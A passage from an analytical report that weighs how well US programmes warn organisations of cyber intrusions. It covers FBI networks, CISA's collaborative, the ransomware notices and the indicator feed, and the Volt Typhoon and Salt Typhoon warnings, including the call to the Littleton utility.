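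Once inside, the hacker could collect members' details without another break-in, because the portal had an interface that supplied them to its search and messaging features. A friend of the hacker wrote a short program to request every record. This story comes from a criminal, but Krebs confirmed that the hacker could send messages through the portal as the executive, and the FBI acknowledged a potential false account.

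The stolen records were fairly sparse. About half had an email address, and the fields for Social Security numbers and birth dates were mostly empty. The fake identity was probably more dangerous than the list. The hacker hoped to keep it long enough to message other executives, who had good reason to trust a fellow member vetted by the FBI. One executive who received a message was the head of security at a major technology firm.

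The FBI messaged InfraGard members about the reported compromise of the group's portal on 14 December, a day after Krebs published the story, according to WaterISAC's *InfraGard Aware of Reports that its Portal may have been Compromised* (2022). Vijayan reported in *Stolen Data on 80K+ Members of FBI-Run InfraGard Reportedly for Sale* that Will Carson, a member who ran IT and cybersecurity at a training company, complained about learning of it from a news outlet and about the "radio silence" that followed.

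The FBI then reverified InfraGard's members and seized the forum where the hacker had offered the data, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). The hacker returned by September 2023 with data stolen from Airbus. The outside identity check on InfraGard's application form would make the same trick harder, though nothing on the form links the check to the breach. Membership has also fallen, from more than 80,000 to a little over 40,000. The reverification may have removed people who had changed jobs or lost interest, in which case the network lost little, but the FBI has not published an explanation for the drop.

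### Has either network produced an actionable warning?

No warning from either InfraGard or DSAC is well documented. DSAC publishes members' success stories, which are presumably its best cases. They include a guest speaker for a conference, advice from other members on securing buildings, and the travel briefing. In the most concrete one, a security manager at Citizens Bank says the council helped him bring in FBI agents from Boston to investigate after criminals stole the online banking credentials of hundreds of people. None of the stories describes a company that stopped an intrusion because of something the council sent.

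The public evidence is weaker still for InfraGard. In the comments on Krebs's article, one anonymous reader who claimed to be a member said they had never seen the network's information help anyone get ahead of a threat. Another said the threat intelligence was very useful, and a third valued the informal exchanges between members, which he said were often ahead of the news. Nobody can verify these remarks, and people who comment on an article about a breach are not a fair sample of InfraGard's 80,000 members.

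DSAC also surveys its members every year to assess the programme. The 2026 survey opens with questions about the main threats in the member's field and whether the member feels equipped to deal with them. The answers may help plan the next training course, but asking when a bulletin last led the company to block or find something would be a better test of the warnings.

The case for notifications by agents is stronger, though far from perfect. All 14 organisations in the audit first heard from the FBI through a phone call or a meeting, and most thought highly of the Bureau. The warning that reached one company nine months late was badly delayed, but it was specific and went to someone who could act, and the company's documented response was to hire a firm to deal with the intrusion. The FBI also approached victims directly, rather than through bulletins to members, when it called a Massachusetts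 utility about Volt Typhoon and notified telecom companies during Salt Typhoon, another Chinese hacking campaign.

Defenders of the networks could accept all of this and still argue that the test doesn't measure what the networks are for. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Cyber Risk Mitigation, Courtesy the FBI* (2025) reports that Jason Cromartie, an FBI deputy assistant director, told compliance officers that companies should build relationships with the Bureau before an attack so that both sides can move faster when one comes. On this view, having an agent's number matters more than the bulletins and lunches, and the benefit comes later, in a case whose file never mentions InfraGard.

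The audit partly supports this argument. FBI agents told the auditors that company officials are much more likely to take a call from an agent they already know, and 13 of the 14 organisations said they shared information with their local field office without being asked. A known contact would also help prevent mistakes such as notifying the wrong person.

But a company can have these contacts without joining a network. Cromartie's own advice includes contacting the local field office and asking for its cyber supervisor, which any company can do. Because DSAC admits only companies that have worked with a field office for six months, its members had FBI contacts before they joined. Membership may still keep these relationships going when people change jobs, or extend them to other offices.

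The FBI could check how much the networks add by comparing how soon agents reach the right person at member companies and at similar companies outside the networks. This would work only if CyNERGY records the times it was designed to record. Reaching that person even a few hours sooner would be useful in a case like Tarn's.

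## What does CISA's civilian channel add?

CISA is less selective than the NSA, which offers its free services only to companies with defence work, or the FBI, whose council of large firms requires at least $2 billion in revenue. CISA's main forum for working with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is open to any operator of critical infrastructure and to other organisations with useful security expertise. CISA also warns individual organisations when ransomware gangs get into their networks, and it runs an automated feed of threat indicators.

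### How the Collaborative works

CISA launched the Collaborative in 2021. PubKGroup's *CISA Launches New Public-Private Defense Collaborative* lists the first industry partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, the telecoms companies AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and the security firms CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye Mandiant. Most of these firms run or protect other organisations' networks, so they can see attacks on many victims at once. The government members include the NSA, the FBI, Cyber Command and ODNI. The Collaborative also works with more than 100 foreign cyber defence teams.

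Members do much of their daily work on the workplace chat service Slack, according to CISA's *JCDC FAQs*. Some channels are permanent and serve one sector, while CISA sets up others for particular incidents and smaller ones for sensitive matters. An engineer who spots an odd server address can therefore ask government analysts and rival companies about it in the same place. CISA expects members to send people who analyse threats or respond to incidents, and it directs policy discussions to other bodies. Members use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour codes, to mark how widely others may pass on what they share.

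Joint planning is slower. Each year the Collaborative chooses the threats that most need a plan, and members with relevant expertise work out who would do what. Most of these groups have no more than 20 organisations, and their work usually results in guidance for a wider audience. In fiscal 2024 the Collaborative released almost 1,300 alerts, advisories and other products, according to CISA's *2024 Year in Review*. That figure excludes the Slack conversations, which are likely to contain the more timely warnings.

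Five of the Collaborative's outside security specialists told Politico that they and many of their colleagues had pulled back from it. *JCDC's Setback* (2024), Business of Tech's summary of the report, gives their reasons as mismanagement and fear of a conservative backlash. (The Trump administration has since accused CISA of targeting conservative speech.) CISA disputed Politico's report. Five people's accounts can't establish how widespread the problem was, but a voluntary forum can lose a lot if a few well-placed researchers stop posting.

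Praise for the Collaborative from named technology firms is harder to find. The closest thing to it may be a letter of complaint to the White House from the Cybersecurity Coalition, a trade group that includes Microsoft, Google and Cisco. The group asked for new leadership and more engagement with the private sector, the Daily Herald reported. The firms probably see some use in engagement if they want more of it, but the letter doesn't show that they value the Collaborative in particular.

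### The AI branch

The Collaborative's AI branch, JCDC.AI, prepares government and industry for attacks on AI systems. In June 2024 CISA hosted the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, where more than 100 experts from government, industry and other countries talked through an invented attack. CISA held another exercise in September and used the lessons from both in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies that develop, supply or use AI can voluntarily share information about security incidents.

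CISA's civilian channel mainly lets companies inform the government. If one AI company reports an attack, CISA can warn the others, much as DC3 does for defence contractors. But that company must first notice the attack and choose to report it.

CISA may also know less about the newest models than other agencies do. In April 2026, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking abilities. The NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to it, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA therefore couldn't run its own tests on a model that might help attackers break into the hospitals and utilities the agency advises.

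### Calls before the ransom note

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files and often steal copies, then demand payment. They rarely do this as soon as they break in, and CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, which started in late 2022, tries to reach victims during the gap. When CISA announced the programme in March 2023, Clayton Romans, an associate director of the Collaborative, said the gap often lasts from hours to days.

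Romans writes in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* that the tips come from security researchers, internet infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies. For example, a researcher watching a gang's server might see a hospital's network connect to it. CISA's field staff then contact the hospital and advise it on removing the intruders. If the victim is abroad, CISA notifies it through that country's cyber defence team.

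Cybersecurity Dive adds US intelligence agencies to the list of sources. But one person familiar with the programme told the outlet that it "depends entirely" on researchers, and another said it relied mostly on private-sector trust groups. So the warning system with the best counts of its warnings in this field seems to make little use of secret intelligence. That probably helps explain why it is fast, since CISA doesn't have to ask another agency to declassify a researcher's tip or reveal a masked name.

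In *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, DeGrazia reports that Dave Stern, who led the programme, said CISA could notify a victim in less than an hour and usually did so on the day it received the tip. Even that can be too slow, because attackers can, according to Stern, take over a network's administrator accounts eight or nine minutes after getting in. They may still need hours to steal and encrypt the data, but they are much harder to remove once they control those accounts.

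Some organisations also suspect that the call is a scam, and even a prompt warning doesn't help if the victim hangs up. Stern advised companies to get to know their regional CISA adviser beforehand and to publish a security contact on their websites.

CISA sent more than 1,200 notifications in 2023 and 2,131 in 2024 up to November, for a total of 3,368. By August 2025 the total had passed 4,300. By these figures, the pace fell from about 200 a month in 2024 to a little over 100 a month in the next nine months. CISA has not explained the drop, which could reflect fewer tips, fewer attacks or less staff time.

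### How many attacks did the calls stop?

By March 2023, CISA had warned over 60 organisations of intrusions since the start of the year. Romans wrote that the agency had confirmed that "many of them" found and dealt with the intrusion before the attackers encrypted or stole anything. This is good evidence for the programme, because the warnings were specific and early, they reached people who could act, and CISA checked what happened next. Most recipients probably didn't already know about the intrusion, or they would have had reason to act sooner. But "many" is imprecise, and CISA named none of the organisations.

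CISA claimed its largest single success in its *2023 Year In Review*, saying that one notification to a mass transit body prevented a $350 million attack. It did not name the body or explain the estimate.

CISA has also counted warnings as prevented attacks. In the 2023 review, it reported notifying 154 US healthcare organisations. On a later page about its main initiatives, it claimed that early alerts had "prevented ransomware encryption in at least 154 healthcare organizations" that year. The numbers are identical, so CISA seems to have assumed that every warning worked, which is very unlikely because some recipients mistake the call for a scam.

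The same doubt applies to CISA's estimate that the programme has saved victims more than $9 billion. That averages about $2.1 million for each of the 4,300 notifications, including any that arrived too late or went to companies that had already found the intruders. The estimate could be right if the programme prevented a few very expensive attacks. CISA probably has the information for a better estimate, because it gives researchers anonymised feedback on what their tips led to. It could publish how many recipients found an intruder, how many removed one in time, and how many never responded.

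The programme's success against criminals may not carry over to spies. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, so a victim that CISA fails to reach will soon learn of the attack, but a spy may try to stay hidden for years. Private researchers may also see less of a careful state hacker than of a criminal gang that attacks hundreds of organisations with the same tools. For 2023, CISA listed mainly schools, universities, hospitals and local governments as recipients and gave no figure for technology companies.

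Stern left on 19 December 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive's sources, he resigned after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a job in Boston with the Federal Emergency Management Agency or resign. They said he was the only CISA employee sending the notifications. Romans had described field staff contacting victims in 2023, so the arrangement may have changed, or Stern may have sent the notices through them. CISA responded that the programme "has not stopped". One source said the agency was preparing several people to replace him, but others doubted that researchers would trust a newcomer in the same way. CISA does not appear to have published a total since August 2025 that would show whether the tips continued.

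### The machine feed

Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA created in 2016, sends indicators directly from one computer system to another. It is free and voluntary, and participants can both contribute and receive indicators. In principle, a company's security software could block a hostile address within minutes, without a person having to relay the warning.

Participation peaked in 2020 and had fallen by 65 percent by 2024, according to the Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The totals below include defensive measures, a smaller category of shared material.

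| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The collapse in 2022 came after one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one security company that joined in March. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the one for federal agencies. The 10.3 million total seems to include most indicators twice, because it is the sum of collections with largely the same contents. The number of different indicators was probably closer to 5 million.

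DHS OIG (2022) found that participation grew in 2019 and 2020, but that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information it shared. The information participants received was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. According to The Record, the next audit attributed a later fall in participation partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping members.

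Companies and agencies told CISA that sorting the indicators was a bigger problem than the number of them. Some security devices can hold only a limited list, so a hospital, for example, has to choose the addresses that matter to hospitals. The feed often lacked the labels needed to make that choice. Many security products also handled its data format poorly. CISA has added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out weak ones, which should reduce false alarms.

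An individual call avoids most of this work. CISA tells one organisation that it probably has an intruder, and the organisation doesn't have to install or join anything beforehand. This helps explain why CISA could notify over 2,000 organisations in a year when only 87 participants from outside the federal government used the feed. The comparison somewhat understates the feed's reach, since one participant may be a security company or an industry group that passes indicators to thousands of others. But those recipients may never know which blocks came from CISA, and nobody seems to count them.

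The auditors asked 135 organisations for feedback on the feed. Ten private participants responded, and the auditors reported that participants found it useful, though organisations that liked the feed may have been more willing to reply. The feed costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close the feed.

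CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in December 2023, when it shut down the separate service that had sent 2,315 of them to a small number of infrastructure companies that year. It had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and labour than "any assumed successes warranted". This suggests that putting secret intelligence into a bulk feed adds little. The judgement doesn't cover secret warnings to a named target, which could be far more useful than another server address.

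### Fewer people to call

CISA lost contractors as well as about a third of its staff. In July 2025 Homeland Security failed to renew a contract with the technology firm ICF in time, and the Collaborative went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and helped manage relations with other agencies. The Collaborative had only a small federal staff to take over this work. CISA said it was reviewing its contracts and taking steps to avoid any effect on operations, but declined to identify those steps.

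The damage to relationships is harder to measure. After Stern's departure, a source told Cybersecurity Dive that the private groups behind many of the ransomware tips were reconsidering how to work with CISA. The agency also withdrew from the 2026 RSAC Conference, a large security industry event, after the organisers appointed former CISA director Jen Easterly as chief executive. CISA told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that it reviewed all such events for their impact and their cost to taxpayers. Missing the conference gives new staff one less chance to meet the researchers whose tips they need, though it won't stop warnings from going out.

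CISA's leaders have defended the smaller workforce. In *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, his testimony to Congress as acting director, Gottumukkala (2026) argued that the agency needed people who were "more capable and technically skilled", not more of them. He promised to prioritize hiring technical specialists. That could improve CISA's analysis, but liaison also depends on people who know whom to call. Stern's case suggests that the agency can lose such a person without a replacement ready.

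Nick Andersen, who became acting director in February 2026, released a new strategy that October. CISA will work with intelligence agencies to make their information more useful in operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026). It will also begin reviewing its core services within 60 days. It has not said which services will lose money or staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). Ransomware notification should be among the cheaper services to keep, if a single employee really was sending all the notices.

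## Did the Volt Typhoon warnings arrive in time?

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state hacking group that has broken into American power and water utilities, telecoms companies, and transport and maritime organisations. US agencies say its main aim is to stay inside these networks so it can disrupt them in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. Microsoft (2023) had only moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. By February 2024 the US agencies had high confidence that it was preparing for sabotage. China denies any involvement.

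A late warning about Volt Typhoon can still be useful. If the hackers are waiting for a crisis, a utility that finds them after two years can prevent a blackout, but it can't get back the network diagrams and passwords they have already copied.

### Few traces to share

Volt Typhoon usually gets in through an internet-facing device, such as a firewall with an unpatched flaw. It takes a password stored on the device and uses it to log in to other machines. It runs Ntdsutil, a Windows tool for administrators, to copy the password database from the server that manages everyone's accounts. It then cracks the scrambled passwords on its own computers and can sign in as an employee. The hackers use what is already on the victim's machines, which security specialists call "living off the land".

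Ordinary indicators don't help much against these methods. The group rarely uses malware once it is inside, so there are few files to search for. Microsoft published 19 fingerprints, all for customised versions of one tool, and had seen the group use such tools only "in rare cases". Blocking server addresses doesn't help much either, because the group sends its traffic through hijacked home and office routers, often in the victim's own area, so the hacker can look like a colleague working from home. The agencies suspect that in some cases the hackers kept to the victim's working hours to avoid setting off alerts.

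In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the joint advisory of February 2024, the agencies acknowledged that conventional indicators of compromise were "generally lacking". They instead described behaviour to look for, such as copying the password database, which leaves entries in the logs. A company that finds a match then has to work out whether the activity came from a hacker or from its own administrator making a backup.

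The search can also fail because the evidence is missing. Windows doesn't record many of the relevant commands unless someone has changed its settings, so a company that turns on the logging after reading an advisory will have records only of later activity. The hackers also delete some logs. The February advisory pointed defenders to certain database records that tend to last longer than security logs, which gives a company some chance of finding an old intrusion.

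Many small utilities can't do this work, and it would help them much more if someone told them that they had an intruder.

### Who knew first?

The public record indicates that companies knew about the Volt Typhoon campaign before the agencies did. Microsoft announced on 24 May 2023 that it had uncovered the campaign, and agencies from the United States and four allied countries published a joint advisory alongside its report. That advisory, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, credited private-sector partners with identifying the activity across US critical infrastructure. The NSA's Collaboration Center and the other agencies thanked 11 companies by name, including Microsoft, Google and Lumen.

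Microsoft had also contacted the customers it knew the hackers had targeted or compromised. It went public because it could see only part of the group's activity and wanted other defenders to look for the rest.

It is less clear who detected the group first. Microsoft dated the group's activity to mid-2021 but didn't say when it had noticed. At a conference in July 2025, Kristina Walter, then the Collaboration Center's director, described a larger role for the agencies. "We, with private sector, with FBI, found them," she said, according to The Record's *NSA*. Both accounts could be true if each side had some of the information. Neither shows that the NSA intercepted something before a company found the hackers.

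Volt Typhoon was discovered late. In the February 2024 advisory, the agencies reported signs that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years, since early 2019 or before. The first public warning therefore came at least four years after the earliest known break-ins.

In December 2023 a court authorised the FBI to enter hundreds of hijacked routers in the United States, delete the group's malware and block the routers' contact with the rest of the botnet. This didn't depend on victims acting on a warning. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024 in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. At that point the FBI was notifying the routers' owners, through their internet providers if it couldn't find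 contact details.

The Justice Department said the operation would have failed without help from numerous private organizations. It also cited a private-sector advisory from December, so at least one company had warned about the activity before the government announced the operation. The operation protected routers only until they were restarted, after which they could be reinfected. Lasting protection required owners to replace their old routers, which the FBI could only urge them to do.

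By the time of the February 2024 advisory, the agencies had first-hand knowledge from helping victims respond to break-ins. They had learned, for example, that the hackers had reached a control system at one organisation and could have moved to a second control system. Companies still supplied some of the information. One industry partner had watched the group steal passwords from a victim at regular intervals.

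Researchers at the security company SecurityScorecard reported in November 2024 that Volt Typhoon had rebuilt its router network, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and FBI Release Joint Statement as Volt Typhoon’s Botnet Resurfaces* (2024). WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, thought the rebuilding had started well before then, because the group had been exploiting another company's network-management servers in August. The FBI's operation therefore seems to have set the group back by less than ten months. In August 2026 the Justice Department and FBI shut down QTRouter, another Chinese system for disguising attacks, though FOX 13 News' *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies* (2026) does not link it to Volt Typhoon.

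### The call to Littleton

The best-documented private warning went to the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility that supplies two Massachusetts towns with a combined population of about 15,000. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, didn't think the utility was an obvious target, since it generates no power and owns no transmission lines.

On the Friday before Thanksgiving week in 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI phoned Lawler. He said that Chinese hackers had broken into Littleton's network and that it was one of about 200 victims. He then asked for Lawler's personal email address so he could send a link to click on. Lawler swore at the agent, took his name and hung up. He later told Lyons, a reporter for The Register, that the call had sounded like a scam.

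Lawler then rang the FBI's Boston office, and the same agent answered. He still refused to give out his details, but he told the FBI to come to the utility at 10 am on Monday. FBI and CISA staff arrived with an unclassified document about Volt Typhoon and an offer of free help. (In another version of the story, the assistant general manager took the original call.)

Littleton had joined a government-funded programme, run by the American Public Power Association, that helps small utilities monitor the computers controlling their equipment. The security firm Dragos had already installed sensors there by the autumn. After the intrusion came to light, Dragos sped up the rest of the work and had its analysts search for the hackers.

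Dragos found that the group had used file sharing and remote desktop connections to move between machines close to the control systems. Lawler said the sensors had also picked up communications with China that shouldn't have been there. The threat became real to him when he saw the activity logs.

The accounts differ on whether Dragos noticed anything before the FBI called. Lyons's article could be read as saying it did, but The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reports that the utility contacted Dragos after discovering the compromise. Dragos's case study describes the search as a response to the discovery and doesn't say that Dragos found the intruders first. If the sensors recorded something earlier, it doesn't seem to have led the utility to act. Littleton therefore probably didn't know about the intrusion until the FBI called.

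The hackers had entered in February 2023 through a firewall. Its maker had released a patch in December 2022, but the outside company that managed Littleton's systems still hadn't installed it by August 2023. Littleton later fired that company.

The intrusion became known for its length, as in SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. That figure is correct only if it includes the period after the FBI's call, when the government wanted the hackers to stay, because fewer than 300 days passed between the start of February and the call.

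Federal officials asked Littleton to leave the security hole open so they could watch what the group did, and they installed their own sensors. This lasted about a month. Lawler said it made him more uneasy than anything before it, because if something had gone wrong, the utility would have knowingly left itself exposed. He agreed because he knew other utilities had been hit and he wanted to help the government.

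In the February 2024 advisory, the agencies gave victims very different general advice, which was to disconnect from the internet at once, or at least stop all non-essential traffic, and reset everyone's passwords. They allowed a less drastic response on accounts if victims needed to avoid alerting the attacker, "e.g., for intelligence purposes". What the agencies learned at Littleton may have improved the guidance everyone else received, but the utility took the risk without its customers' knowledge.

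The hackers were out of the network about a week before Christmas, and the firewall had finally been patched. With CISA's help, Littleton rebuilt its network from scratch to separate the important parts from one another and avoid copying over a hidden way back in. In August 2024, federal specialists spent three weeks trying to break in, and Lawler said the defences worked.

It isn't certain what the hackers took. A Dragos expert told The Record that they wanted operating procedures and grid layout data, which would help them decide where to attack. Dragos found that no sensitive customer data was involved. Lawler told Lyons that the hackers had accessed the servers, but he wouldn't say that anything about the utility's substation or engineering was compromised.

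CBS News reported that the hackers were caught before they had operational control. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a short summary of a magazine article on the case, attributes this to the separation between the office and control networks. But the power association's account describes a flat network, in which anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything. Dragos also listed mixed office and control traffic among the utility's problems. The hackers may have been able to go further but hadn't yet.

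A case in the February advisory shows how far the hackers might have got. They spent nine months moving through a water organisation's network and reached a server with saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The advisory also mentions, apparently as a separate example, a break-in through the same model of firewall as Littleton's. The agencies didn't name the victims, so these may be other organisations.

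### Advisories and a call on the five tests

| Test | Advisory, May 2023 | Call to Littleton, November 2023 | Advisory, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly: commands and files to search for, but no named victims | Yes: the utility learned that it was a victim | Partly: more detail on behaviour, but no named victims |
| Early | Years late for some break-ins, but before any known sabotage | About nine months late for the break-in, but before any known sabotage | At least five years late for some break-ins, but before any known sabotage |
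| Reached someone able to act | Security firms, yes; small utilities, doubtful | Yes, after a weekend of doubt | Yes, for the owners who then found the hackers |
| New to the recipient | To many, but not to the companies that supplied the findings | Probably | Apparently, for those same owners |
| Documented action | Weak: Microsoft added detections to its products, but from its own findings | Yes: a search, removal of the hackers and a rebuilt network | Partly: the NSA reports that owners found the hackers, but gives no names or numbers |

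The May advisory could have helped Littleton. It came out three months after the break-in and six months before the FBI's call, and it listed the make of Littleton's firewall among those Volt Typhoon commonly hijacked to hide its traffic. Microsoft's report identified the same maker's devices as the group's way in. The patch was free and already available. But Dragos named the "overwhelming volume of security advisories" and a lack of specialist staff among Littleton's difficulties, so one more advisory was easy to miss.

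The call contained much less technical information than the advisory. Its most useful information was that Littleton was a victim, which the advisory couldn't provide. When hackers leave few indicators, telling victims they have been hacked may be the most valuable thing an agency can do, provided it can identify them.

None of these accounts explains how the FBI knew about Littleton. The FBI was preparing its operation against the hijacked routers at about the same time, and it might have seen which organisations the routers were connecting to. If that guess is right, the FBI could have identified victims without an intercept from abroad, but it couldn't have called Littleton until it had found the routers.

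Lawler now advises other utilities to get to know their regional FBI office before anything happens. He told the power association that Littleton had verified the agents within the week and would have reacted faster if they had already known each other. This supports the FBI's case for building relationships with companies, but knowing the agents would probably have saved little time. Littleton had gone about nine months without a warning. It then lost a weekend to doubt and left the hole open for about a month at the government's request. Identifying Littleton as a victim sooner would have helped far more than an existing relationship with the FBI.

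There is better evidence that the February advisory succeeded than that the May one did. Walter said that after its publication, owners of critical infrastructure contacted the agencies to confirm that they had found evidence of Volt Typhoon and to ask for help. If so, a public document led victims to discover intruders, even though it named none of the victims. The evidence would be much stronger if the NSA said how many owners reported this and whether they removed the hackers.

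An advisory may also help companies that never act on it, a benefit the five tests don't count. Brett Leatherman, the FBI's head of cyber operations, argued at the same conference that publicity had forced the hackers to pull back and abandon methods they had used. But as the hackers change their methods, an advisory describing the old ones becomes less useful.

### How many victims remain?

Nobody has published a count of the victims who found Volt Typhoon because of a warning. The figure of 200 comes from what the FBI told Lawler in November 2023, and accounts differ on whether all of them were utilities. It is the number of victims on a list and doesn't show how many of them the FBI reached, how many believed the caller, or how many got the hackers out. Microsoft didn't say how many customers it had notified.

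The list was probably also incomplete. When reporters pressed US officials for a total in 2024, the officials said any number was "likely an underestimate", according to The Record.

Officials have since given mixed assessments. In the spring of 2025, Leatherman told The Record (*The FBI's Brett Leatherman gives the latest 'Typhoon' forecast*) that the group was "still active" and looking for outdated devices to take over. But he saw no build-up on the earlier scale, and he was confident that the FBI and its partners had left the hackers unable to do substantial damage to critical infrastructure. Walter went further that July, saying the hackers had "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks.

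Five months later, Zachary Tudor of the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, told a House subcommittee that China's hackers are "pre-positioned" to attack the electric grid and other infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2025). He was speaking about Chinese government-linked hackers in general, so he may not have been contradicting Walter about this group. But a utility manager who heard both would have trouble deciding whether to keep looking.

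Walter's claim is also difficult to check. Finding fewer intruders could mean that the hackers have gone or that they have got better at hiding. Walter and Leatherman both say that exposure made the hackers change their methods, so a company that searches for the behaviour described in 2024 and finds nothing can't be sure its network is clean.

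## Who warned whom during Salt Typhoon?

Salt Typhoon is the name of both a Chinese state espionage campaign inside telecom companies and the hackers behind it. CISA and the FBI announced in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies. The hackers had also accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered requests from US law enforcement (CISA, 2024).

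Call records show who called whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what anyone said. The hackers also collected location data from hundreds of phones around Washington and reportedly broke into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks*. The most damaging loss may have been material about court-approved wiretaps, which investigators conduct through systems run by the carriers. The New York Times reported that the hackers got a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring, according to TipRanks. China could use such a list to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching.

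The White House confirmed in late December 2024 that the hackers had breached nine telecom companies (Fortune, 2024). US officials have alleged that the targets included AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile. China denies responsibility.

### Who found the hackers first?

CISA, Microsoft and the FBI each have some claim to the discovery. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, gave the agency's version in *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats* in January 2025. By her account, CISA's specialists had earlier detected the same hackers on US government networks. That information, together with tips from industry, helped law enforcement get copies of servers the hackers were renting. The copies showed how far the campaign had spread, and the agencies then notified known and suspected victims.

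The Salt Typhoon hackers may already have been inside the carriers when CISA found them on a federal network. CyberScoop's headline places the detection "before telco compromises", but Easterly gave no date and claimed only that her staff saw the hackers before understanding who they were: "We saw it as a separate campaign, called another goofy cyber name."

According to GeekWire's summary of a New York Times report, Microsoft's researchers spotted unusual activity earlier in 2024, which led to a secret investigation that summer. Without them, the carriers might still not have known. TipRanks adds that Microsoft alerted the government, Verizon and AT&T. This evidence is second-hand, but GeekWire reports that US officials credited Microsoft, and they had no obvious reason to do so when their own agencies could have claimed the credit.

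In their first joint statement on the intrusions, on 25 October 2024, the FBI and CISA said the FBI had "identified specific malicious activity targeting the sector", after which the two agencies "immediately notified affected companies". They didn't say when the FBI identified the activity, so outsiders can't check how quickly the agencies notified the companies.

All three accounts could be true. Most likely, CISA first found a group it didn't recognise, Microsoft then noticed unusual activity in 2024 and raised the alarm, and investigators connected the two findings and obtained the servers. The FBI and CISA could then have used the server copies to work out which other companies to call. On this reading, a private company gave the first warning that carriers were under attack, and the government's main contribution was to find the other victims, which was valuable because Microsoft can't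 get a court order to copy a hacker's server.

None of these accounts mentions an NSA intercept. The agency may have had one and kept it secret, but the discovery can be explained without one.

The discovery also came late. The Times reported that the hackers had been inside the largest carriers for more than a year, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *PRC cyber-espionage campaign penetrates US telecom infrastructure* gives a minimum of eight months.

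### What the carriers found

T-Mobile has given the most detailed account of any carrier. Its chief security officer, Jeff Simon, told Cybersecurity Dive in early December 2024 that the company began receiving intelligence about Salt Typhoon that summer. With help from government and private partners, his staff searched T-Mobile's network for the methods the hackers were known to use and found nothing.

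In the autumn, T-Mobile's routine monitoring detected suspicious activity on some of its routers. The intruders had been active for less than ten days. They were exploring the network and had tried to reach less than 1 percent of its routers. T-Mobile traced them to another carrier, a wireline company whose cables it used to move traffic, and cut the connection. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (2024), Simon said the attackers had not reached any calls, texts or voicemails, and that the other carrier might still have intruders in its network.

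By Simon's account, the intelligence T-Mobile received did not lead it to these intruders. It may have helped indirectly, since a company that has spent months looking for a group is probably quicker to investigate an odd login. But Simon credited normal monitoring, and the most useful warning then went in the other direction. T-Mobile had caught the intruders early enough to see how they got in, which is very hard to work out after a long intrusion, and it passed the details to the government and other carriers. (He wouldn't describe the method publicly, because he didn't want the hackers to learn what T-Mobile knew.)

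This success warrants caution. T-Mobile couldn't say whether the intruders were Salt Typhoon. The company had acknowledged eight data breaches between 2018 and early 2023, so it had a poor record to overcome. The Times reported that its chief executive had at first doubted that the Chinese had got in. Senator Chuck Grassley wasn't satisfied with the public statements and sent the company a list of questions, starting with how and when it had discovered the attack (Grassley 2024).

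The other carriers have disclosed much less. AT&T and Verizon announced in December 2024 that they had contained the incident and that the hackers no longer had access, according to Wikipedia's *Salt Typhoon*. Simon's explanation of why T-Mobile's case was unusual gives some reason to doubt such assurances. If hackers have been in a network for a long time, the company often can't tell how they got in, so it can't be sure it has blocked that route. On a press call that month, FBI and CISA officials also would not say that the group had left any of the networks it had entered.

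### The warnings spread outward

The public learned about the campaign from newspapers. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that hackers had breached a "handful" of internet providers, and in October it named AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, as CRN's *5 Things To Know On The ‘Salt Typhoon’ ISP Hack* recounts. A small provider that the FBI hadn't called could have read about the threat weeks before the agencies confirmed it.

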